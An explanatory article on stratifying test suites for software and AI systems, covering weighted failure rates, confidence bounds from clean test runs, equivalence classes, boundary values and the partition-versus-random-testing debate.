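# Stratifying AI Test Suites by Difficulty and Type of Input

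## What it means to stratify a test suite

A test suite is a collection of inputs that testers run through a system, and a way to judge the outputs. Stratifying the suite means dividing the inputs into groups, so that testers can pick tests from each group and report results for each group. Software engineers have worked this way since at least the 1970s. Engineers who test automated vehicles divide driving by road type, weather and traffic. Researchers who build AI benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule) divide the questions by subject or difficulty.

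They all do it because they can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A program that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible inputs, and a tester who ran a billion of them every second would need more than 580 years. A language model, which produces text in reply to text, accepts far more. A tester therefore sees perhaps a few thousand inputs and has to draw a conclusion about all the others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model can answer safely throughout a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it is handling billions of requests. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, opens with his remark.

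### Inputs, oracles and failure rates

The *input space* is the set of all inputs a system could receive. *Guidelines for statistical testing*, a manual from City University in London for suppliers of the European Space Agency, includes in one input every variable that affects the software's behaviour and that the testers control during a run. If a control program reads two variables 100 times in a run, one input is a list of 200 numbers. By the same logic, one input to a chatbot is the whole conversation so far plus anything the system remembers from earlier ones. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this complication by considering only tasks that each start in a fresh session.

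An *oracle* is whatever decides whether an output is right, such as an answer key, a human expert, or another program. Oracles sometimes pass bad outputs and fail good ones. The arithmetic below assumes an oracle that makes no mistakes.

The *failure rate* is the probability that the system fails on an input drawn from a stated distribution. For a conventional program, the uncertainty is about which inputs will arrive, since a program that fails on some input will normally fail on it every time. Language models add a second source of chance, because the same prompt can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

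The distribution of interest is usually the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the inputs a system meets in use. Two groups of customers can experience very different failure rates from identical software because they ask it for different things. A benchmark score is an average over the questions the benchmark's builders happened to collect. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, which people often confuse. As the trade outlet ExecutiveGov summarises them, benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across the broader population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy matches the success rate in use only if users ask questions from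 that population in the same proportions.

Many suites aren't designed to match the operational profile. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) distinguish testing that looks for failures from testing that seeks confidence. A tester who wants to find failures should choose strange inputs that are likely to break something, while one who wants to know how the system will perform in ordinary use has to imitate that use. The pass rate on a suite of deliberately difficult inputs is useful for debugging, but it isn't an estimate of how often users will encounter failures.

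### Strata and partitions

A *stratum* is one of the groups into which testers divide the input space or the suite. The division is a *partition* if every input falls into exactly one stratum. Natural groupings often don't meet this condition. For example, "questions in Spanish" and "questions about medicine" overlap, and a question in Welsh about football belongs to neither. Testers usually fix this by crossing the groupings (Spanish and medical, Spanish and not medical, and so on), which produces a partition but also more strata, some with very few inputs.

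Testers of language models divide inputs in two main ways. One is by meaning (what the input is about or asks for). Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues split tasks into broad domains such as law and coding, and then split coding into Python and C++. The other is by difficulty, on a scale that someone has to define. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested language models that read a chemical's page in the European regulator's database and return its official hazard statements. They put substances with one hazard statement in one stratum and substances with two or more in the other.

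In that example, the measure of difficulty, the number of hazard statements, is part of the answer. Testers can sort test items this way because they have the answer key, but nobody can sort live requests this way before the answer is known. As Tunctürk and colleagues note, sorting a log of real requests would take a stand-in visible in the input, such as the size of the molecule. Sorting by subject or language doesn't usually have this problem.

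### The overall failure rate as a weighted sum

Suppose a partition has $k$ strata. Let $p_i$ be the *stratum weight*, the share of the operational profile that falls in stratum $i$, and let $\theta_i$ be the failure rate on inputs from that stratum. The probability that an input lands in stratum $i$ and also fails is $p_i\theta_i$. Each input lands in exactly one stratum, so these probabilities add up to the overall failure rate:

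$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i\,\theta_i$$

Zhu and colleagues trace this formula in the testing literature to a 1984 paper by Duran and Ntafos, though it is just the law of total probability. It holds however varied the inputs in a stratum are, because $\theta_i$ is an average over the stratum. Assumptions matter when a tester has to estimate $\theta_i$ from a few tests. The tester either draws those tests at random, in the proportions in which users would send them, or assumes some form of *uniformity*, meaning that inputs in one stratum all pass or all fail, or at least share one failure probability.

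*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), a report on testing AI within stated operating conditions, gives an example with only two strata. A developer promises a customer in Germany that an image classifier will tell cats from dogs with 90% accuracy. The classifier is right on 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The customer hires two testers, who each collect 1,000 pictures.

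| | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Actual mix in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

One tester reports that the developer kept the promise and the other that the developer broke it. Both labelled and counted the pictures correctly, but they measured different quantities because each collection weights dogs and cats differently. Germany has roughly three dogs for every four cats, so the customer will see a failure rate of $\frac{3}{7} \times 15\% + \frac{4}{7} \times 5\%$, or about 9.3%.

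Both testers could have reached this figure from the results they already had, by computing the accuracy on cats and on dogs separately and applying the German weights. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a replication study on language models that write code, uses this estimator. It multiplies the observed share of failures in each stratum by the stratum's share of a dataset that represents operational use, and adds up the results. Re-weighting adds no evidence, so the first tester's figure for dogs would still rest on 100 pictures.

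The chemical-hazard study shows how much the weights can change a result. The weakest of its three models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, failed none of 20 runs with single-statement substances and 30 of 70 runs with the others. Tunctürk and colleagues gave the two strata weights of 0.20 and 0.80 respectively, which puts the raw overall failure rate at about 34%. Swapping the weights would give about 9% from the same test results. The team declared these weights rather than measuring them from a usage log, so the 34% depends on a judgement about use as well as on the tests.

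### What a clean run of tests establishes

Often every test passes. The observed failure rate is then zero, but this rarely justifies believing that the true rate is zero too. A simple calculation shows how high it could still be.

Suppose the true failure rate is $q$. One test passes with probability $1-q$, so $n$ independent tests all pass with probability $(1-q)^n$. If the failure rate is higher than $q$, a clean run is less likely still. A tester who picks $n$ large enough that

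$$(1-q)^n \le a$$

can respond to a clean run by rejecting every failure rate of $q$ or more at level $a$. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because $\ln(1-q)$ is negative, gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln a}{\ln(1-q)}$$

For $q = 1\%$ and $a = 0.05$ (95% confidence), the right-hand side is about 298.1, so the tester needs 299 tests. The same formula gives 29 clean tests for a bound of 10% and 2,995 for a bound of 0.1%. When $q$ is small, $n \approx 3/q$, because $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$ and $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$. A bound ten times tighter therefore requires about ten times as many tests.

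The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 299 tests at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of failing less than 1% of the time. Calculating that chance would require some prior belief about how good such systems tend to be.

The formula also works in reverse, giving an upper bound on the failure rate after a test of a given size with no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to tests that try to provoke harmful outputs. Zero harmful outputs from 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set called AdvBench, bounds the rate below 0.57%. This is fairly good evidence that a harm occurs less often than once in a hundred prompts, but almost no evidence about whether it occurs once in a hundred thousand.

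Two conditions stand behind all these numbers. One is independence. In the chemical-hazard study the best model, GPT-5-mini, passed all 90 of its runs, and 90 independent passes would bound its failure rate below about 3.3%. But those runs were ten repetitions on each of nine substances. If repetitions on one substance always come out the same way, there are really only nine tests, and the bound is about 28%. (Even that is generous, since the team did not choose the nine substances at random.)

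The other condition is that the tests come from the distribution the claim is about. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a tool that turns plain English into a formal engineering notation and succeeded on all 604 test cases. From this result, the paper puts the failure rate below about 0.5%, but only for cases from the mixture it tested. Kaur explains that failures could all lie among inputs that the suite almost never samples but users submit constantly. Without some assumption that links the suite's distribution to the users', passing every test places no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

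### Four coverage claims

A *coverage claim* is a statement about untested inputs that rests on which strata the testers covered and what results they got. "We tested the system across all categories" could mean any of the following:

1. Every stratum on the list received tests.
2. The list of strata is complete.
3. The overall failure rate is below some bound.
4. The failure rate in every stratum is below some bound.

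Anyone with the test log can check whether every listed stratum received tests, but the answer would be the same if the system had failed half of them. Drawing conclusions about untested inputs requires a further assumption, such as uniformity. Software engineers have many similar coverage rules for deciding when a suite is adequate, but Zhu and colleagues concluded in 1997 that it was still unclear exactly how passing such a suite relates to a program's reliability.

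Completeness is harder to check, because a missing stratum is by definition not on the list. Adding a stratum called "everything else" makes any list complete on paper, but the tester still has to find out what that stratum contains. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses a closely related problem about kinds of failure instead of kinds of input, which is how likely the next session is to produce a kind of failure that no test has produced so far. The classic estimate, published by I. J. Good in 1953, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If 12 kinds of failure each appeared exactly once in 1,000 sessions, the estimate would be 1.2%. Li and colleagues construct an upper bound on this probability that stays valid however often the developer checks it and whenever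 the developer stops testing. The bound requires sessions sampled from real use, or from a distribution whose relation to real use the developer knows. It also limits only how often a new kind of failure will appear, and a rare one could still be very harmful.

The 299 clean tests bound only the overall failure rate, and individual strata can fail much more often. Since $p_i\theta_i$ can't exceed $\theta$, an overall rate of $\theta$ implies only that $\theta_i \le \theta/p_i$ for a single stratum. If the overall failure rate is 1%, a stratum that makes up 1% of use could fail every time. Wiesbrock gives an example where this would be intolerable. A rail system may miss at most one person in 100 million on the tracks. Suppose it misses people with light skin at a rate of $10^{-10}$ and people with dark skin at $2 \times 10^{-8}$. With equal numbers of each, the average is about $10^{-8}$,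 which Wiesbrock counts as meeting the requirement, even though the system misses people with dark skin 200 times as often. Wiesbrock concludes that the requirement has to hold for each group separately.

A bound that holds in every stratum is the strongest of these claims about failure rates. If the strata form a partition, it implies the same bound on the overall rate, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. This is true for any weights, so the claim still holds if users change how often they send each kind of input, as long as the mix inside each stratum stays the same. This claim requires evidence in every stratum, and random sampling from the operational profile supplies very little where the weights are small. Of 299 tests drawn that way, a stratum with a weight of 1% would receive about three, and three tests without a failure would bound its failure rate only below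 63%.

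## Equivalence classes in software testing

Bounding a stratum's failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 tests with no failures. Software testers often run only one test per stratum, because they group inputs that they expect the program to treat in the same way. Testers call such a group an *equivalence class* and the technique *equivalence partitioning*. The current professional definition comes from ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus of an international board that certifies software testers. According to the syllabus, if a test with one value from a class detects a defect, a test with any other value from the class should detect it too, so one test per class is sufficient.

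### One input and one rule

For example, a ticket machine might ask for the passenger's age. Under its specification, passengers aged 0 to 5 travel free, those aged 6 to 17 pay €5, those aged 18 to 64 pay €10, those aged 65 to 120 pay €7, and the machine rejects any other input.

The tester first lists what someone could enter in the ticket machine's age field, such as whole numbers or, if the machine has a full keyboard, text. The tester then uses the specification to divide these inputs into classes. A class is valid if the machine should sell a ticket for its inputs and invalid if the machine should reject them. Finally, the tester picks one input to represent each class.

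| Class | Kind | Required result | Representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Invalid | Reject | −4 |
| 0 to 5 | Valid | Free | 3 |
| 6 to 17 | Valid | €5 | 11 |
| 18 to 64 | Valid | €10 | 40 |
| 65 to 120 | Valid | €7 | 70 |
| Above 120 | Invalid | Reject | 150 |
| Not a whole number | Invalid | Reject | "ten" |

ISTQB defines coverage as the number of classes with at least one test divided by the number of classes the tester identified, so these seven tests give 100% coverage. A tester who forgot about text inputs would also have reached 100%, with six tests.

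Suppose the programmer wrote "if the age is at most 18, charge €5" instead of "at most 17". All seven tests pass, even though every 18-year-old is charged half price. The class from 18 to 64 contains one age that fails and 46 that pass, and the tester happened to pick one of the 46.

Programmers make this kind of mistake often enough that testers have a standard remedy, *boundary value analysis*, which adds tests at the edges of the classes. The two-value version uses the smallest and largest member of each class. For the ticket machine these are −1, 0, 5, 6, 17, 18, 64, 65, 120 and 121, and the test at 18 exposes the mistake. The three-value version also tests both neighbours of each value, for a total of 20 tests.

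*Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus* (Hamburg and Roman, 2025) shows which errors the extra tests catch, using the example of a login name that must have at least 6 characters. A programmer who wants to detect names that are too short might compare the length with 5 or 6, using any of the operators <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >. Of the twelve possible conditions, only "≤ 5" and "< 6" are right. Tests with lengths 5 and 6 expose eight of the ten wrong conditions. They miss "= 5", which would accept a name with 4 characters, and "≠ 6", which would reject a name with 7. Adding lengths 4 and 7 catches both.

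Boundary testing requires that the input has an order, that the classes have no gaps in that order, and that the output visibly differs on the two sides of the edge. Hamburg and Roman describe a bank that charges 1% on each trade but never less than €1, rounded to the nearest cent. The rule changes at €100, yet trades of €100.00 and €100.01 both cost €1.00, so tests there can't show whether the programmer put the change in the right place. The nearest amounts that can are €99.49, where 1% would give €0.99, and €100.50, where it gives €1.01. When several inputs interact, the basic technique does not readily apply, and testers need an extension called domain analysis. Boundary tests look for a misplaced or missing edge, so if the ticket machine went wrong only at age 37, neither the boundary values nor the representatives would reveal it.

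### Combining several inputs

Most programs' behavior depends on more than one factor. The best-known way of extending equivalence classes to such programs is the category-partition method, which Ostrand and Balcer developed at Siemens and described in *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests* (1988). The tester lists everything that could affect how one function of the program behaves, including external state such as the contents of a file. Each relevant property becomes a *category*, and the tester splits each category into *choices*, which are equivalence classes for that property. A software tool then combines the choices into *test frames*, and the tester turns each frame into a test by filling in concrete values.

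Their worked example is a command that prints every line of a file that contains a pattern. It has seven categories, including the length of the pattern, whether the pattern is in quotation marks, and how often it occurs in the file. With two to four choices in each category, there are 1,944 combinations. Many of these contradict themselves, such as an empty pattern that contains several blanks, and constraints that rule out the contradictions leave 678. The tester then marks four choices as errors that should produce the same result regardless of the other choices. If the file doesn't exist, for instance, the form of the pattern shouldn't matter. This reduces the number of combinations to 125. Marking three more choices as special cases that need only one test each reduces it to 40.

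The first cut removes tests that nobody could run, but the cuts from 678 to 40 depend on assumptions about how the program behaves. If the command crashed on a missing file only when the pattern contained a quotation mark, the 40 tests could easily miss the crash.

Ostrand and Balcer report on a version-management system of about 35,000 program statements, for which the method produced 1,022 test cases. The tests led the team to 39 bugs. An independent group then tested the system further and reported 61 more problems, 19 of them implementation faults. The team tried no other method on the same system, so these figures show that the tests were useful, but not that the partition did better than another way of choosing a thousand inputs.

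The classification tree method, which Grochtmann and Grimm introduced in 1993, arranges the same information as a tree. Suppose the ticket machine accepts cash, debit cards and credit cards. "Age" and "payment" are two branches. Payment divides into cash and card, and card divides into debit and credit, a distinction that only makes sense for cards. The tester builds a test by picking one class from each branch. According to Wiesbrock, the car industry uses the method extensively.

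For valid ages, the three paying age groups can each pay in three ways, and the free ticket for under-sixes brings the total to ten combinations. But four tests are enough to include every class at least once, which ISTQB calls Each Choice coverage. If those four tests pair seniors with cash, they can't reveal that the machine fails to apply the senior discount when the passenger pays by credit card. The number of combinations multiplies with each new property, so testers of larger systems can rarely run them all.

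### What uniformity assumes

Representatives, boundary values and test frames all rely on uniformity. For a program that behaves the same way every time, let $f(x) = 1$ if the program fails on input $x$ and $f(x) = 0$ if it succeeds. A class $D$ is uniform if

$$f(x) = f(y) \quad \text{for all } x, y \in D$$

The members of a class then either all pass or all fail. Those that pass can have different outputs, as long as each output is correct.

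The idea goes back to *Toward a theory of test data selection* (Goodenough and Gerhart, 1975), which examines when a successful test can show that a program has no errors. The answer depends on the rule a tester uses to select a set of tests. The rule is *reliable* for a program if the program passes either all the sets the rule allows or none of them. It is *valid* if, whenever the program has an error, it fails at least one allowed set. If a rule has both properties, passing a single set proves the program correct, because an error would make the program fail some allowed set, by validity, and therefore all of them, by reliability.

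Neither reliability nor validity is much use alone. The rule "test only age 40" is reliable for the faulty ticket machine, because the machine passes every time. Any rule that isn't valid for a program is reliable for it, since an invalid rule is one under which a faulty program always passes. Howden pointed out in 1976 that no computable rule has both properties for programs in general. Goodenough and Gerhart wrote that the practical use of their theorem depends on showing that a test is reliable.

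*Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains* (Weyuker and Ostrand, 1980) moved the requirement from the whole test set to the individual class. Its *revealing subdomain* is a uniform class in this sense. *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications* (Bernot, Gaudel and Marre, 1991) later made the assumption explicit by deriving finite test sets that only correct programs pass, provided that stated hypotheses about the program hold. On this view, a test suite is incomplete without a list of the hypotheses under which passing every test shows that the program is correct.

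For systems that will always make some mistakes, Wiesbrock replaces this with a statistical version, in which the tester should keep refining the classes until samples from the same class are likely to have equal failure rates. Suppose an image classifier misreads 15% of dogs. If the rate is about the same across coat colors and snout lengths, "dog" can remain one class. If the classifier misreads 30% of black dogs, which make up a third of all dogs, and 7.5% of the others, the average is still 15%, but the tester should split the class. The comparison is between samples rather than single pictures because a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same picture has a failure rate of either 0% or 100% on that picture.

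The statistical form requires more than one test per class, because a class with a 15% failure rate passes a single test 85% of the time. But the rate measured on a class stays correct even if the mix of inputs within it changes, for example when a customer photographs more black dogs than the tester did. Wiesbrock concedes that testers with realistic resources can hardly refine the classes systematically, and recommends modelling them as finely as possible.

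### Why perfect classes are out of reach

If every input belongs to a uniform class, passing one test from each class proves that the program is right on every input. A partition into uniform classes exists for every program. The inputs the program handles correctly form one class and the rest form another, so two tests would be enough. But nobody can draw this partition without already knowing which inputs the program fails on.

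Hamlet and Taylor show that the same problem affects classes that look much more natural. They group the inputs once by the output the specification requires and once by the output the program gives, with an extra group for inputs on which the program gives no output. Crossing the two groupings produces cells whose inputs share one required output and one actual output. These two outputs agree only in the "diagonal" cells. If one input is tested from each non-empty cell, the tests all succeed if and only if the program is correct.

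If the program is correct, every test succeeds. Conversely, suppose every test succeeds. An input from an off-diagonal cell would have failed, so all the off-diagonal cells must be empty. Every input therefore lies in a diagonal cell, where $P(x) = S(x)$.

One example is a program that reads three side lengths and names the type of triangle. This version wrongly calls some isosceles triangles equilateral and gives no answer for scalene triangles, whose sides all differ.

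| Required answer | Program prints "equilateral" | Program prints "isosceles" | Program prints nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilateral | Right | (empty) | (empty) |
| Isosceles | **Wrong** | Right | (empty) |
| Scalene | (empty) | (empty) | **Wrong** |

A tester who works from the specification sees only the rows and picks one triangle from each. The scalene test exposes the missing answer. The isosceles row is harder to test because the code gets some of its triangles right and others wrong. Suppose the code prints "equilateral" whenever the first two sides are equal. Then a triangle with sides 5, 5 and 8 fails, but one with sides 8, 5 and 5 passes, and the tester has no reason to choose one over the other.

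Testing more isosceles triangles would make a miss less likely, but even if they all passed, the wrong cell might not be empty. The tester could show that it is empty by reasoning about the code, but that would be a proof of correctness and would leave nothing to test. Hamlet and Taylor call the partition "in principle perfect but perfectly useless for testing". If the tester instead accepts classes that mix passing and failing inputs, dividing the inputs may not make the problem any easier. Hamlet and Taylor also warn against hindsight, because after a failure in the field, someone can always describe a finer partition that would have caught it.

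This argument rules out certainty, but imperfect classes can still be useful. A class in which nearly every input fails is almost as good as a uniform one. Hamlet and Taylor used simulations to study how much such classes help compared with random tests. Weyuker and Ostrand also described a weaker kind of class, one that is revealing for a particular error. As Ostrand and Balcer explain, if that error is present and affects any member of the class, every member fails. The ages from 18 to 64 form such a class for the error "the full price is wrong", but not for the error "18 counts as a child". A tester can often judge how a specific mistake would affect a group of inputs without knowing whether the program contains it.

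Overlapping classes cause a further difficulty. A common testing method runs every statement in the code at least once, which groups together all the inputs that run a given statement. Most inputs run many statements, so they belong to many groups. Hamlet and Taylor suppose that every input that runs statement 13 fails and every input that runs statement 42 passes. An input that runs both statements would then have to both fail and pass. Two groups that share an input can therefore both be uniform only if all the inputs in both groups pass or all of them fail.

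Crossing the groups for statements 13 and 42 restores a partition, with "13 only", "42 only" and "both" as separate classes. These classes may be uniform even though the original groups weren't, for instance if the program fails only when both statements run. One test from "13 only" and one from "42 only" would then cover both original groups but miss every failure. Merging overlapping groups doesn't help, because every input runs the program's first statement, so all inputs end up in a single class.

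### What makes uniformity plausible

Testers of ordinary software have two reasons to expect the inputs in an equivalence class to pass or fail almost uniformly. First, the specification defines which inputs the program should treat alike. For example, it may state that everyone aged 18 to 64 pays €10. Second, testers can read the code to see which inputs the program actually treats alike. If ages 30 and 40 take the same branch, and that branch sets the price to €10 without using the age again, a test at 40 is very good evidence about 30.

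Weyuker and Ostrand's procedure crosses these two groupings and takes one test from each resulting class. In the faulty ticket machine, the specification groups age 18 with 19, but the code groups it with 17. Crossing the groupings therefore puts 18 in a class of its own, and the test from that class reveals the mistake.

Neither reason is proof. A branch can do arithmetic with the input, and ISTQB gives the example of a division that fails only when the denominator is zero. The classes can also depend on facts that aren't in any specification. In another example from Ostrand and Balcer, the tester of a sorting program treats all lists of 2 to 100 items as equivalent. A tester who knew that the program reserves memory in blocks of 256 might add classes for lists of fewer than, exactly and more than 256 items.

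A trained neural network lacks the branches that could be used to sort its inputs into classes. As Wiesbrock explains, nobody writes rules for telling cats from dogs. Training adjusts many parameters until the network correctly classifies as many training pictures as possible, and nobody knows what the individual parameters mean. In a standard image classifier, every picture goes through the same sequence of calculations, so grouping pictures by their path through the code would put them all in one class. Some researchers instead measure how many of the network's individual units a test suite activates. In Wiesbrock's view, such measures can point to systematic errors but don't establish that the network is good enough for its purpose.

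The specification can still require the answer "cat" for every picture of a cat, but it can't define a cat in terms of pixels the way the ticket rule defines a senior by age. Testers can say which pictures the network should treat alike, but they can't read from its code which ones it does treat alike. The same is true of language models, since no line of a model's code separates questions about law from questions about medicine. A developer whose network misreads one cat also has no branch to correct, whereas correcting a branch in the ticket machine fixes it for every age that takes that branch.

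### What the method does well

Equivalence classes are still a useful way to find bugs. Hamlet and Taylor criticize partition testing but call it an essential part of software development. Classes that come from the specification are particularly good at finding missing logic, which Hamlet and Taylor describe as the most common programming mistake. If the programmer forgot the senior price, tests designed to run every line of the code might never include a senior, because no line handles seniors. The test at age 70, which comes from the specification, would show that the machine charges seniors €10.

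Extracting equivalence classes from a specification can expose problems before there is a program to run. It requires a close reading, and testers often find that the specification is ambiguous or contradicts itself. Ostrand and Balcer regard the questions testers then send to its writer as a form of testing. Once there is a program, a class in which almost every input fails helps the programmer find the fault. Hamlet and Taylor give the example of a programmer who worries about two items being assigned the same slot in a table, makes a class of such inputs, and finds that the program usually fails on them.

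Partitioning is easiest to justify when failures are rare and catastrophic. If a dangerous situation arises once in a million uses, 10,000 tests drawn at random from the operational profile have only about a 1% chance of including it. A tester who suspects the danger can give it its own class and test it right away. Hamlet and Taylor consider this the only way to attack such failures, and suggest deriving the classes from a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it. But this works only if somebody has thought of the danger. And once the programmers have fixed all the faults that a set of classes was designed to find, passing the same tests is no evidence that the program is free of other faults.

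## Whether partition testing beats random testing

Since testers can't know that their classes are uniform, they need another reason to spread tests across classes instead of picking inputs at random. Researchers have compared *partition testing*, which takes a set number of tests from each class, with *random testing*, which draws all the tests from the whole input space regardless of class. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the debate to two books of the late 1970s. Glenford Myers called random testing "probably the poorest" way to design tests, while Thayer, Lipow and Nelson recommended it for the final test of a program.

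### Two detection probabilities

Most of these comparisons use the probability that the tests reveal at least one failure. Since $n$ independent random tests all pass with probability $(1-\theta)^n$, where $\theta$ is the overall failure rate, they reveal a failure with probability

$$1-(1-\theta)^n$$

In partition testing, the tester draws $n_i$ tests at random from class $i$, which has failure rate $\theta_i$. The program gets through unscathed only if it passes all the tests in every class, so the tests reveal a failure with probability

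$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-\theta_i)^{n_i}$$

For a fair comparison, the $n_i$ add up to $n$.

Suppose class A contains 90% of the inputs and class B the other 10%, the program fails on 1% of all inputs, and the tester can run 10 tests. Random testing finds a failure with probability $1-0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%, wherever the failures are. Partition testing with five tests in each class can do better or worse, depending on which class contains the failures. If they are all in B, then B has a failure rate of 10%, and the tests find a failure with probability $1-0.9^5$, or 41%. If they are all in A, then A has a failure rate of 1.1%, and the probability is 5.4%.

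| How the tester spends 10 tests | All failures in A | All failures in B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 5 in A, 5 in B | 5.4% | 41.0% |
| 9 in A, 1 in B | 9.6% | 10.0% |

The even split helps if B has the higher failure rate. The tester is then more than four times as likely to find a failure as with random tests, but only a little over half as likely if A has the higher rate. The 9-to-1 split barely differs from random testing, because random tests would fall into the two classes in roughly that ratio. If both classes had a failure rate of 1%, every split would give a 9.6% chance of finding a failure.

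### What the simulations found

In *An Evaluation of Random Testing* (1984), Duran and Ntafos simulated programs with 25 or 50 classes and compared one test per class with the same number of random tests. They drew the size of each class at random. Each class had a 2% chance of having a failure rate above 98%, and otherwise its failure rate was below 4.9%. The two methods performed almost equally well, even though partition testing should benefit when nearly all inputs in a class pass or nearly all fail. With 25 classes, 32 random tests were as effective on average as 25 partition tests. Random testing also saves the work of defining the classes, so Duran and Ntafos suggested that it may often be more cost effective.

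Hamlet and Taylor found this so counterintuitive that they repeated the simulation. With 25 classes, partition testing found a failure with probability 0.75 and random testing with probability 0.66. The 0.75 is probably a bit high by chance. The average failure rate of a class is $0.02 \times 0.99 + 0.98 \times 0.0245$, or about 4.4%, so 25 tests in independent classes should find a failure with probability $1-0.956^{25}$, or about 0.67. Another of their runs with essentially the same settings gave 0.68 for partition testing and 0.58 for random testing. Partition testing was ahead by about 0.1 in both runs.

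Hamlet and Taylor then varied the number of classes, the number of tests per class, the share of failure-prone classes and how uniform the classes were. Partition testing always did better, but they report that random testing was at least 80% as effective in every case.

These programs were very bad, with an average failure rate of about 4%. Hamlet and Taylor also considered a simpler case with equally large classes, one test in each, and all the failures in a single class. With 50 classes and an overall failure rate of 1%, half the inputs in that class fail, so partition testing has a 50% chance of finding a failure and random testing has a 39% chance. If the overall failure rate is 0.1%, the chances are 5.0% and 4.9%. Partition testing has its largest advantage when every input in the class fails. It is then certain to find a failure, while random testing finds one about 63% of the time.

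The original simulations also assumed that the classes random tests seldom reach are no more likely to fail than the others. But testers often define a class because they suspect that an unusual situation causes failures. When Hamlet and Taylor made failure-prone classes less likely to receive random tests, the gap grew to as much as 0.71 against 0.48.

In a more extreme version, random tests rarely reached 24 of the 25 classes. Hamlet and Taylor held the overall failure rate constant by adjusting the failure rate of the remaining class. When overall failure rates were low, partition testing was clearly better as long as each rare class had at least a 1% chance that all its inputs would fail. When they cut that chance to 0.1%, random testing was significantly better, since most of the partition tests went to rare classes that had few failures.

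The uniformity of the classes mattered surprisingly little. In one experiment, letting the failure rates of the bad classes range from 20% to 100%, instead of from 90% to 100%, made partition testing at most 22% less effective. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that a few classes with unusually high failure rates are more useful than many nearly uniform classes with ordinary failure rates. They therefore proposed "suspicion testing", in which testers concentrate on the parts of a program most likely to be faulty, such as a routine written by the least experienced programmer, one that has failed before, or one that makes a designer uneasy.

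### Demanding assurance from every class

Hamlet and Taylor's second model is much less favorable to partition testing. It concerns a tester who wants assurance that no failure is hiding in any class, however rarely users would encounter it. Suppose there are $L$ classes, each with an independent probability $p$ of hiding a failure, and the tester will accept a probability $h$ that at least one of them does. Then

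$$h = 1-(1-p)^L$$

so $p$ has to be about $h/L$. With 20 classes and $h = 0.001$, each class has to meet a limit of about 0.00005. By the formula for clean runs, 90% confidence in that limit takes about 46,000 tests without a failure, and the tester needs them in all 20 classes, which makes about 920,000 tests.

A random tester has to meet only the overall limit of 0.001, for which the same formula gives about 2,300 tests. Hamlet and Taylor set a much higher requirement. They count a pass and a failure in each of the 20 classes as separate outcomes, 40 in all, and use a result from Leslie Valiant's theory of learning to calculate that 48,300 random tests would be enough to rule out an unseen outcome. Partition testing still needs about 19 times as many. They print a ratio of 38, twice what their formulas seem to imply. Partition testing looks better in this model only if the tester accepts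 very low confidence.

Hamlet and Taylor themselves doubted this model. The number of random tests it requires depends on how the inputs are divided, even though random testing doesn't use the division. The model also treats tests as independent draws from all the ways the program could execute, but testers can choose only inputs, and some executions are extremely hard to trigger through inputs.

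The result also depends heavily on what the tester wants to show. The limit for each class is strict because 20 classes share one small allowance for hidden failures, and a rarely used class counts as much as a heavily used one. A tester who only wants to show a low overall failure rate doesn't need to divide the limit by 20, because the overall rate is a weighted average of the class rates.

### The case for proportional allocation

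Elaine Weyuker and Bingchiang Jeng published the first mathematical analysis of the question in 1991. They showed that partition testing can be better than random testing, equally good, or many times worse, depending on how far the classes concentrate the failures and how many tests those classes receive. Most of their conditions involve failure rates that nobody knows before testing, but one requires only that all the classes be the same size and receive the same number of tests. Partition testing is then at least as likely as random testing to find a failure.

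Classes are rarely the same size. In 1994, T. Y. Chen and Y. T. Yu extended the result to classes of any size, provided the tester allocates tests in proportion to size. This follows from the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. In its weighted form, for non-negative numbers $x_i$ and positive weights $p_i$ that add up to 1,

$$\prod_{i=1}^{k} x_i^{p_i} \le \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i x_i$$

Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs in class $i$, so that the class receives $n_i = np_i$ tests, and let $x_i$ be its pass rate, $1-\theta_i$. Then

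$$\prod_{i=1}^{k} (1-\theta_i)^{p_i} \le \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(1-\theta_i) = 1-\theta$$

Raising both sides to the power $n$ gives

$$\prod_{i=1}^{k} (1-\theta_i)^{n_i} \le (1-\theta)^n$$

The left side is the probability that partition testing misses every failure, and the right side is the same probability for random testing. So partition testing is never more likely than random testing to miss them all. The two sides are equal only when every class has the same failure rate.

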